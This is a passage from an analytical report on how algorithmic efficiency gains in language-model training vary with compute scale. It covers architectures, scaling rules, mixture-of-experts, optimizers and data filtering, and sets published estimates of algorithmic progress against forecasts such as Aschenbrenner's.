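Nearly all the experiments described so far used models far smaller than the leading ones. How well their results carry over depends on whether a technique's gain multiplies with the gain from scaling. Suppose a technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at 10^19 FLOP, and a developer adopts it while also raising training compute a thousandfold. Effective compute rises 2,000-fold if the technique's gain is still 2 at the new scale, 10,000-fold if it has grown to 10, and only 1,000-fold if it has shrunk to 1.

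### Parallel and diverging curves

In the scaling curve L(C) = E + K/C^γ, the removable loss is K/C^γ. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this loss falls in a straight line as compute grows, and γ sets how steep the line is. A technique with a constant gain moves the line sideways without changing its steepness. A technique that raises γ makes the line steeper, so its advantage over the old method widens with compute. A technique that lowers γ may help small models and harm large ones.

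Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function, f(C). A model trained with the new method and a compute of C/f(C) performs as well as one trained with the old method and a compute of C. If K and γ describe the old method and K′ and γ′ the new one, setting the two removable losses equal gives

f(C) = (K/K′)^(1/γ′) × C^(1 − γ/γ′)

When γ and γ′ are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale.

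### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and modern Transformers of many sizes and fitted a line to each architecture's best results. The removable loss was 39.7·C^−0.067 for the LSTM and 86.2·C^−0.093 for the Transformer. Putting these constants into the formula gives f(C) ≈ C^0.28/4,200, so the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

| Compute | Gain if this is the LSTM's compute | Gain if this is the Transformer's compute |
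|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 7 | 15 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 49 | 220 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 340 | 3,200 |

The left-hand column, which follows the definition of f(C), shows that a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP using 340 times less compute. The right-hand column shows that to match a Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, an LSTM would need about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the gap between the two is much larger at that scale. The columns would be identical for a technique with a constant gain. A forecaster who wants the effective compute of a planned Transformer needs the right-hand column.

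All these numbers are rough. Because the exponents are rounded to three decimal places, the 340 could be anywhere from about 200 to 560, and the 3,200 anywhere from 1,400 to 7,400. The largest Transformers in the experiment used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the bottom row extrapolates the lines to 50,000 times as much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the exponents by 25 percent, their estimate of all progress up to 2023 fell to a seventh or rose elevenfold.

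The LSTM's slope may also be too shallow. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for large LSTMs could narrow the gap. Still, at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the fitted lines give a gain of about 77, close to the 60 that Ho and colleagues estimated from historical data.

The later changes to the Transformer barely altered its slope. The "Retro" version with four older parts had a removable loss of 74.9·C^−0.089, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between its exponent and the modern version's 0.093 as negligible. If the fitted exponents are exact, however, the gain from the newer parts grows by a factor of 1.8 between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP. A small experiment can easily miss a difference in slope that matters a great deal at the scale of a leading model.

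### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The gain from dividing compute better between parameters and data can also depend on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Under their rule, ten times the compute means 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow about equally.

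Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching by assuming that the published Chinchilla formula was correct. They worked out the loss of a model built by Kaplan's rule, then found how much compute the better division would need to reach the same loss. The table gives the results of their formula, along with the same calculation using the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

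| Compute under Kaplan's rule | Gain, published constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18 | 7.8 |

At 10^24 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, the best choice is about 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. Limited data causes 85 percent of the removable loss in the Kaplan model at this scale, compared with about half at 10^19 FLOP.

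The two rules agree near 10^19 FLOP and diverge above and below it, so the gain shrinks and then grows as compute increases. A researcher who compared them only at 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP would have concluded that the gain was disappearing. According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan and colleagues were themselves misled partly by the small size of their models. It's unclear how many developers ever followed Kaplan's rule, so the table shows how much the switch could have helped, not how much it contributed to real models.

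### The same models can show rapid progress or none

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if a developer built a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with the same design but more compute each time, the models' gain over LSTMs would grow by about 63 percent a year. They estimate that the gain over dense Transformers, which use every parameter for every token, would stay constant at 2, so the models would show no yearly improvement against that baseline.

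In this example, the Transformer's gain over LSTMs grows with compute, even though nobody invents anything new after the first year. The growth rate depends on which model's compute the forecaster takes as given. The fitted lines imply that the gain grows by 48 percent a year if the LSTM's compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, and by 73 percent a year if the Transformer's compute grows at that rate.

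A forecaster can easily count this growth twice. A forecast based on the Transformer's own scaling curve already includes the benefit of the curve's steeper slope. Multiplying the result by 1.63 for every year of "algorithmic progress" would add that benefit again. A forecaster can safely extend a historical rate of progress only if it was measured relative to the same algorithm whose scaling curve the forecast uses.

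### Mixture-of-experts models

The 0 percent in this example depends on the gain from mixture-of-experts designs being the same at every model size, but newer experiments suggest that this gain grows with size too. In these designs, many small networks called experts replace some of the model's layers, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters without using more compute per token.

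Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first found good settings and a good balance of model size and data for both dense and mixture-of-experts models, then varied one feature of the experts at a time, using between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The gain over dense models grew as total compute rose and as a smaller share of the experts handled each token. For their best design, the fitted formula gives a gain of about 4.5 at 10^20 FLOP and just over 7 at 10^22.

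To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are used for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. They trained both on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times as much compute. The final losses differed by only about 0.01, and the mixture-of-experts model had a slightly higher average test score, 45.5 against 44.0. Results on individual tests varied widely, with the mixture-of-experts model leading by 16 points on one set of programming problems and trailing by 12 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The definition of the gain lets each design use its own best amount of text, but here both used the same amount, so the test supports a gain of roughly seven without measuring it exactly.

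In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) found much larger gains, 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40-fold beyond 10^25. They fitted a scaling law to over 100 runs, with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters trained on 16 to 130 billion tokens. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Krajewski's sparser design, in which a smaller share of the experts is active. They also point out that Krajewski's team used the same training settings at every scale, which can make a comparison unfair.

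The larger estimate also relies on a doubtful extrapolation. The irreducible loss is 0.47 in the law of Krajewski and colleagues but 1.82 in the corrected Chinchilla formula. Different texts and tokenizers change this number, but they are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two teams do agree that the gain rises with compute, by about a quarter for every tenfold increase according to one formula and about 15 percent according to the other.

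An influential 2022 study by Aidan Clark and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models at very large sizes. Both later teams attribute that prediction to the study's fixed training set of 130 billion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models do best with more text and less compute per token than dense models. At 10^22 FLOP, the rules Tian and colleagues fitted give an optimum of about 320 billion tokens for a mixture-of-experts model, compared with 180 billion for a dense one. Large mixture-of-experts models therefore run short of data and fall behind when the amount of text is fixed. The older prediction may still apply to developers who have run out of good text, because their training set is effectively fixed too.

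Gundlach and colleagues say that better ways of scaling the number of experts came after the period they studied. If the gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense Transformers rises by a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, then the gain grows by about 15 percent a year instead of staying at a factor of 2.

### Optimizers

Newer optimizers may show the reverse pattern. Muon, Soap and similar optimizers work on whole matrices of parameters rather than on each parameter separately. Developers have often reported that their new optimizers train models up to twice as fast as AdamW.

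Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on one to eight times the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla's rule recommends. For all but the largest models, they tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time until no change helped. Careful tuning removed much of the reported advantage over AdamW. In one widely copied set-up, a better learning rate alone doubled AdamW's training speed.

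The best optimizers had a speedup of 1.4 on the smallest models, meaning that AdamW needed 1.4 times as much text to reach the same loss. The speedup fell to about 1.3 on mid-sized models and only 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. These speedups also leave out the extra computation that matrix-based optimizers need, which is up to 10 percent per step and could cancel a gain of 1.1. However, the speedup grew when models of a given size trained on more text. Because model size and the amount of text have opposite effects, a forecaster has to know how a developer will divide extra compute between them.

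Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that poor settings for the larger models explain the decline. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as models get wider and deeper. With these rules, the optimizers Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished when the rules were wrong.

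That is a plausible explanation for the earlier result. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2 percent change in loss can correspond to a 40 percent change in compute, so slightly worse settings for Muon would be enough to hide its advantage. Neither experiment tested a model larger than 1.4 billion parameters, so the gain for a leading model remains uncertain.

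Fitting a separate scaling law to each optimizer doesn't reliably show whether an optimizer's advantage grows or shrinks with scale either. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained more than 250 models with five optimizers. Their fits gave Muon smaller exponents than AdamW, which suggests that Muon's advantage shrinks with scale. But the fits also gave Muon a lower irreducible loss, 1.90 against 2.11, which would mean that AdamW could never catch up. The irreducible loss should depend on the text, not the optimizer. Leaving out a single run changed the constants so much that the fits can't support either conclusion.

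Volkova and colleagues propose a law with the same exponents for every optimizer and two factors that measure how well each optimizer uses parameters and data. This law predicts new results better than the separate fits, which suggests that any difference in slope is small over the range they tested. But identical exponents make the compute-equivalent gain constant by assumption, as the factors a and b did in the earlier derivation.

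### Data filtering

Filtering web text helps a small training run, but it can do harm with enough compute. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as more training helped, repeating the text many times if necessary, and measured the loss on three cleaner collections.

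The unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on it when compute was high. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better on unfiltered text than on text from any of the four looser filters.

A small training run can't use all the available text, so it works best with only the good part. A large run uses up the good part and gains less from each repetition, while the discarded pages still contain something new. Even very poor text can help. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order, models with 330 million parameters eventually did better than those trained without them, except in the run with the most shuffled text, which hadn't yet caught up. Pages that state falsehoods fluently could be more harmful, but a brief check found far fewer pages that contradicted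 the answers to a set of test questions than pages that supported them.

Whether filtering helps depends on the amount of text as well as on compute. For a model with a billion parameters, the raw text overtook a standard filtered version after about one pass over 670 million tokens (roughly 4 × 10^18 FLOP), three passes over 2 billion (roughly 4 × 10^19), and ten over 10 billion (roughly 6 × 10^20).

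For all 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues predict a crossing near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest pre-training runs. Two ways of extending the trend gave similar answers, but both extend it from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many. They tested only dense models and no artificially generated text. Such text could postpone the crossing by giving developers more good text. Forecasters can still count filtering as a gain for the next few models, but a gain measured on a small run is likely to be too high for a larger one.

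### Carrying a gain to a larger model

To use a small experiment in a forecast, the forecaster needs the gain and its slope. If the gain follows a power law, then

f(C) = f(C₀) × (C/C₀)^s

where C₀ is the compute in the experiment and s is the slope. Take a technique with a gain of 1.5 at 10^19 FLOP. At 10^25 FLOP, its gain is 3.0 if s is 0.05, 1.5 if s is 0 and 0.75 if s is −0.05. The same small experiment is compatible with a technique that doubles in value and one that makes a leading model worse.

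Estimating s requires measurements at two or more scales, and extrapolating from them magnifies their errors. If a researcher measures the gain at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP with an error of 5 percent each time, the error at 10^25 FLOP is about 23 percent. That may be tolerable for one technique, but the calculation assumes that the gain follows a power law, and the gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's didn't.

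Laboratories face the same problem when they choose which techniques to adopt. If they test ideas on small models and try only the successful ones on larger models, they will notice when a technique's gains fade with size, but they will miss any technique that does nothing for a small model and a lot for a large one. Lists of known improvements therefore probably contain too few techniques that work only at large sizes, especially lists compiled by researchers who can't afford large experiments.

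### Progress when compute stops growing

If many gains depend on scale, progress in methods might slow once training runs stop growing. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research group Forethought in August 2026, argues that the evidence could move a forecast in either direction.

Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of that slower progress came from the Transformer. If the future resembles the past, efficiency should improve at the slower rate or less when compute is fixed.

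The argument for faster progress is that each increase in compute may make a new set of methods worthwhile. If so, the number of useful methods at 10^18 FLOP is a poor guide to how many researchers would find at 10^27 or 10^32. Even if compute stopped growing at a very high level, they might still have many methods left to discover. Nobody has measured how many methods become useful at each scale, so this argument supports greater uncertainty more than it supports a forecast of faster progress.

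Both arguments rest mainly on evidence about pre-training loss. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also gains from scale, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reinforce its successes. But no one has published a curve of compute-equivalent gain against compute for reinforcement learning.

Whether gains depend on scale matters for proposals to limit AI development. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on better methods, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Forethought argues that if much of that decline depended on growing training runs, the cap would stay effective for longer and the research restrictions would be less necessary. In that case, better methods would be harder to hold back under a plan that let training runs keep growing,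 because a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100 at the new scale is hard to overlook, even in a clumsy first version.

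## Whether the combined gains add up to the observed progress

Researchers can check a combined estimate against past progress. If the gains from a list of techniques adopted over ten years multiply to 3,000, the compute needed for a given result should have fallen about 3,000-fold in that time. If it fell much further, the list is missing something or the gains combine differently. But the observed fall is also an estimate, with errors as large as those in the listed gains.

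### Measuring the trend

The most widely used figure is the eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues. They measured progress by the loss on WikiText and the Penn Treebank, collections of encyclopedia and newspaper text that researchers have long used to test language models. They gathered results for more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and could use 231 of them. The scaling law they fitted has a time term:

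L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the publication date in years, and a and b set how fast the two errors shrink when model size and data stay the same. The value of a parameter grows at a/α per year and the value of a token at b/β per year. Effective compute grows at the sum of these rates.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the law by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred variant gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

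The often-quoted total of 22,000 comes from extending the trend from 2014 to 2023. The paper that reports it calls this a naive extrapolation and notes that nothing in its data shows a gain of even 10,000. Because the gains compound, the total is extremely sensitive to the rate. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives about 190, while 4.5 months gives 17 million.

### Hidden differences between laboratories

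The fitted law treats all models from the same date as equally well made. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could bias the result in either direction, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

If the laboratories with the best unpublished methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes their low losses to the data, so it overstates the effect of data and understates progress. The opposite happens if a laboratory with excellent methods stays ahead without much data and so doesn't collect more. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45 percent a year, the fit estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between hidden quality and data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

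One comparison suggests the published rate is too high. Experiments that hold the method fixed give a data exponent, β, of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Since progress in using data is b/β, an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

Whitfill's objection is sound, but the full correction is too large. The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, so dividing 22,000 by nine would be a mistake. If all progress had been nine times slower, the halving time would be six years and the 22,000 would shrink to about 3. That is less than the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured even in tiny models when going from the LSTM to the modern Transformer.

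### Faster estimates from test scores

Later estimates use test scores instead of loss. Tests quickly become too easy, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 of them into one scale covering 179 models. The paper assumes that a model's score on each test is an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps up to date.

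The conversion from capability to compute comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family uses one training recipe at several sizes, so differences within a family show the effect of compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, capability at a given amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

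The estimate depends heavily on the choice of model family. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that gains don't depend on scale, because the data were too sparse to test that.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute. Its estimate of 60× per year depends on subjective weights for the levels. The estimate also measures how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability, which may be easier than reaching it first, since they can train on a stronger model's answers.

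Anson Ho reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026 and found estimates of progress ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though he says this guess could easily change.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
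| Test scores of leading models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Anson Ho's judgement, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Cheapest model at each capability level | 60-fold | |

Test scores also depend on post-training and on training data chosen to resemble the tests, while loss on encyclopedia text mostly doesn't. A list of pre-training techniques should therefore explain the top row of the table, but a forecaster who compares the list with the lower rows will find a gap that those techniques can't explain.

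### Adding up the known techniques

Gundlach and colleagues checked whether the improvements on their list account for the observed 22,000-fold gain. At about 10^15 FLOP, they multiplied their measured gain of 7.9 by published figures of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, about 3 for data and about 1.6 for tokenizers. The product is 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

At the compute of 2023's notable models, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the total is much larger because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. They left out data and tokenizers here and multiplied three factors:

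| Source | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Mixture-of-experts designs and the newer Transformer parts | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

That is 6.5 times less than 22,000. But a halving time of 9.2 months over nine years also gives 3,360, and 9.2 months is well within Ho and colleagues' interval.

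The dates don't quite match either. Gundlach and colleagues treat 22,000 as the gain from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues give it for the period starting in 2014. Halving every eight months for eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000, and the gap would be 28-fold.

The total also depends on how the gains are combined. For the newer Transformer parts, Gundlach and colleagues used the gain of 1.33 from their joint test instead of 3.55, the product of the separate gains. Full multiplication would have raised the total to about 9,000 and closed most of the gap. But they also used the original constants for the Chinchilla scaling law. The corrected constants reduce the gain of 3.7 to about 2.4 and the total to about 2,100.

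The extrapolated slopes matter far more. Changing the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25 percent gives totals from 485 to 35,860 if the losses at 10^16 FLOP stay as measured, and from 17 to 2.16 million if no measured point is held fixed. The wider range exaggerates the uncertainty because its lines no longer match the losses in the experiment. The narrower range still includes 22,000, so the list is compatible with the trend but doesn't confirm it.

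The two studies also disagree about where the gains came from. The Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the progress in Gundlach and colleagues' total, on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues estimated its gain at a factor of 7.2, or about 20 percent of the progress. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to Ho and colleagues, but it comes from an older machine translation experiment that Ho and colleagues cite.) Because the estimates for the largest item differ by a factor of about 50, the similar totals are weak evidence that the list of gains is right.

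### What could fill the gap

Better data is an obvious possible explanation for the 6.5-fold gap, because the combined gain of 3,360 doesn't include it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, with a claimed 10-fold gain for a newer one. Either figure would account for much of the gap. But Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training data only slightly improves the loss on a fixed text. If he is right, data explains the rapid progress in test scores better than it explains the observed gain of 22,000.

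Anson Ho also attributes much of the recent progress to data. At his rate of 10 times a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a millionfold gain, but the two models' designs don't differ enough to plausibly explain that. Training on another model's outputs can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. However, some studies that tried to exclude models trained this way still found very fast progress.

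Methods whose gains depend on scale could explain the trend without a long list of inventions. Forecasters usually multiply the quality of algorithms, A, by training compute, T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A alone to 1,000 changes nothing, but raising T to 1,000 as well brings capability to a million. Under ordinary multiplication, the better algorithms would have raised capability tenfold even without more compute. While A and T grow together, the two rules are hard to tell apart from capability alone.

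The historical data are inconclusive. Ho and colleagues also tried variants of their law with different or changing exponents, and these predicted the losses of left-out models almost as well as the preferred version. Anson Ho sees evidence against relying on scale alone, because capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

The list may also be too short. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations when the field had produced more than 40. The commenter listed methods from three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2:

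- splitting the network into hundreds of small experts
- compressing the model's stored record of earlier text
- training the model to predict several tokens ahead
- using another model to reword training texts
- MuonClip, a version of the Muon optimizer that kept a run of 15.5 trillion tokens stable

Hans Gundlach replied that these methods matter but came after mid-2023, the end of the period the study covers. They can't explain a shortfall up to 2023, although a forecast made now has to include them. Several of them save memory or prevent failed runs instead of reducing the number of operations, so they may have no compute-equivalent gain to multiply.

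Older small techniques could still have contributed. If their gains multiplied fully, ten missing techniques with a gain of 1.2 each would give a combined gain of 6.2, almost exactly the gap. With a composability exponent of 0.5 for every technique after the first, the combined gain would be only 2.7.

### Compute multipliers and double counting

Estimates from inside AI laboratories often cover more than training compute. Amodei defines his compute multipliers by cost, includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its chips, and says new hardware has the same effect. In 2020, his team estimated that algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 1.68 a year. In 2025, he guessed that the factor was about 4, because progress had probably sped up and the earlier figure left out hardware and gains in running models efficiently.

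Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, takes this to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, which he finds implausible. Commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68x per year in 2020 to 4x per year in 2025, the total gain over those five years would be about 120-fold, compared with 1,000-fold at a constant 4x per year.

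Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, and delays in passing data between them reduce the figure to 40 percent. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring the figure back to 60 percent. This is a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider who assumed the company was using all its chips at 60 percent has already included that gain in the estimate of added compute.

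New chips create a similar problem. If they can do faster, less precise arithmetic, engineers may have to adapt the training method to work with that arithmetic. The saving then shows up as both better hardware and a better algorithm.

A commenter's figures support the idea that engineers mostly work to keep utilization from falling. Large training runs used 30 percent of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019, 46 percent in 2022 and about 40 percent in 2024. Individual optimizations may have saved a great deal, but utilization rose less than twofold overall.

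Double counting can't explain the gap between 3,360 and 22,000, because Ho and colleagues counted operations rather than dollars, but it does affect comparisons with Amodei's figure. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys 30 percent more operations each year. If Amodei's factor of 4 includes that gain, a factor of about 3.1 is left for software, which is close to the 2.8 from the loss data.

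### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes tested his view on nanochat, Karpathy's small open model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. According to Karpathy, nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight H100 chips, for $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, and Byrnes suggests how it might divide:

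| Source | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 30 percent a year for seven years |
| Better algorithms | 5 | Judgement |
| Optimization for the hardware | 2.5 | Judgement |
| Better data | 8 | Judgement |
| Product | 600 | |

Byrnes offers this only as a plausible split. Once he had a total of 600 and a hardware factor of 6, the other three factors had to multiply to 100. Many other combinations also multiply to 100, so the agreement with the total is not evidence for the individual figures.

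The split also assumes that the gains multiply. Data would have to give the same eightfold gain with GPT-2's recipe as with nanochat's, and no one ran the experiment to test this. The grid of old and new recipes and data gives reason to doubt it, because changing both together over 2019 to 2025 gave about a 15-fold gain, while the separate gains multiplied to 43-fold. If algorithms and data jointly contributed 15-fold here instead of 40-fold, optimization would have to contribute 6.7-fold instead of 2.5-fold to reach the same total.

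nanochat provides a check on the eight-month trend as well, since it reaches a fixed level of ability at a much later date. In Byrnes's split, only algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, by a factor of 40 in total or about 1.7 a year. Even if the full factor of 100 came from fewer operations, the rate would be 1.9 a year. The trend of 2.8 a year would have produced a gain of about 1,450. So compute requirements for a model of GPT-2's ability seem to have fallen more slowly than the trend implies. Either the trend is too steep, or much of the gain appears only in larger models.

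### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a forecast that multiplies the gains from whole categories of improvement by adding up their orders of magnitude. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his term for post-training, tools, scaffolds and longer thinking. He concluded that by the end of 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

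His best guess was that effective compute would grow 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, within a range of 1,000 to a million. But growth of half an order of magnitude a year from each of two sources gives only 10,000-fold in four years. Reaching 100,000-fold therefore requires compute itself to grow a thousandfold, which he called plausible, rather than the hundredfold he called very likely.

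Growth in training compute of half an order of magnitude a year is a factor of 3.2, somewhat below the 4.1 that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. That estimate was cautious, although Anson Ho's remark about the past year suggests that compute growth has since contributed less.

For algorithmic progress, Aschenbrenner relied on Ho and colleagues' estimate and on a similar one for image classifiers from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). That paper shows that such estimates can depend heavily on the level of accuracy chosen. The compute needed to reach 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88 percent halved every 0.67 months. These rates amount to yearly gains of about threefold and 250,000-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a statistical model to all the data, which gave a halving time of about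 nine months.

For language models, Aschenbrenner also listed public evidence such as Chinchilla's scaling rule, mixture-of-experts designs and falling prices, from which he estimated a 10- to 100-fold gain between GPT-2 and GPT-4. His forecast of another hundredfold gain in four years uses the top of that range. Prices are also weak evidence about training, because a small model that has learned from a larger one is cheap to run however much the larger one cost to train.

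The forecast multiplies the gains from compute and algorithms, which treats them as independent. If many algorithmic gains appear only at larger scales, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. Both could then fall short of the forecast together, so the range of possible outcomes is wider than it would be if the two trends were independent.

Aschenbrenner thought laboratories might run out of text for training. Llama 3 had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens, and he estimated that all of Common Crawl contained about 30 trillion after deduplication. He expected laboratories to get around this limit with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but did not separately estimate how much they would gain from these methods.

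He didn't include a number for unhobbling in the total, though he thought its past gains were at least roughly as large as those from compute or algorithms. He also predicted that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to think for much longer. Based on results from the board game Hex, he estimated that using 10,000 times as many tokens on a problem might help as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. OpenAI released its first reasoning model a few months later, and Epoch AI's central estimate of the initial gain was a factor of 10.

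Ho, Denain and colleagues provide a way to compare the total with what happened. In their data, the capability of leading models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Dividing these rates by the value of compute in the Llama families turns them into orders of magnitude of effective compute:

| Period | Capability units per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Range across Llama families |
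|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| After April 2024 | 0.69 | 1.8 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

The earlier rate is close to Aschenbrenner's one order of magnitude a year, about 0.5 each from compute and algorithms. The later rate is about 0.9 higher. Aschenbrenner gave no yearly figure for unhobbling, but the increase fits his view that it contributed at least as much as compute or algorithms. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the change to the months when developers began to use more reinforcement learning and let models reason at length. One of its four measures, based on programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training hasn't focused on tasks of that kind.

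According to Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 122 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in late 2026, or about 14 points a year. On Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 was 1.05 units above GPT-4 in August 2025. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about 1.4 units on that scale if capability grew at the slower rate of 0.35 units a year over that period. At the faster rate, leading models would have completed another jump of that size in early 2026, well before Aschenbrenner's deadline.

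His forecast of rapid progress has therefore held up well, though progress exceeded his total for compute and algorithms alone. But the index measures only the combined result, so it would be the same if compute and algorithms had contributed less than he expected and post-training more, or if large gains had partly overlapped. A better test of his arithmetic would be to train a new model to GPT-4's level. His best guess implies that by the end of 2027 this should take a hundredth of the compute GPT-4 used.

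## What laboratories' secrecy hides from the forecaster

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, but most forecasters know only what laboratories publish and release. They can't see:

- methods that a laboratory uses but hasn't published
- published methods that a laboratory tried and rejected
- models that are stronger than any the laboratory has released

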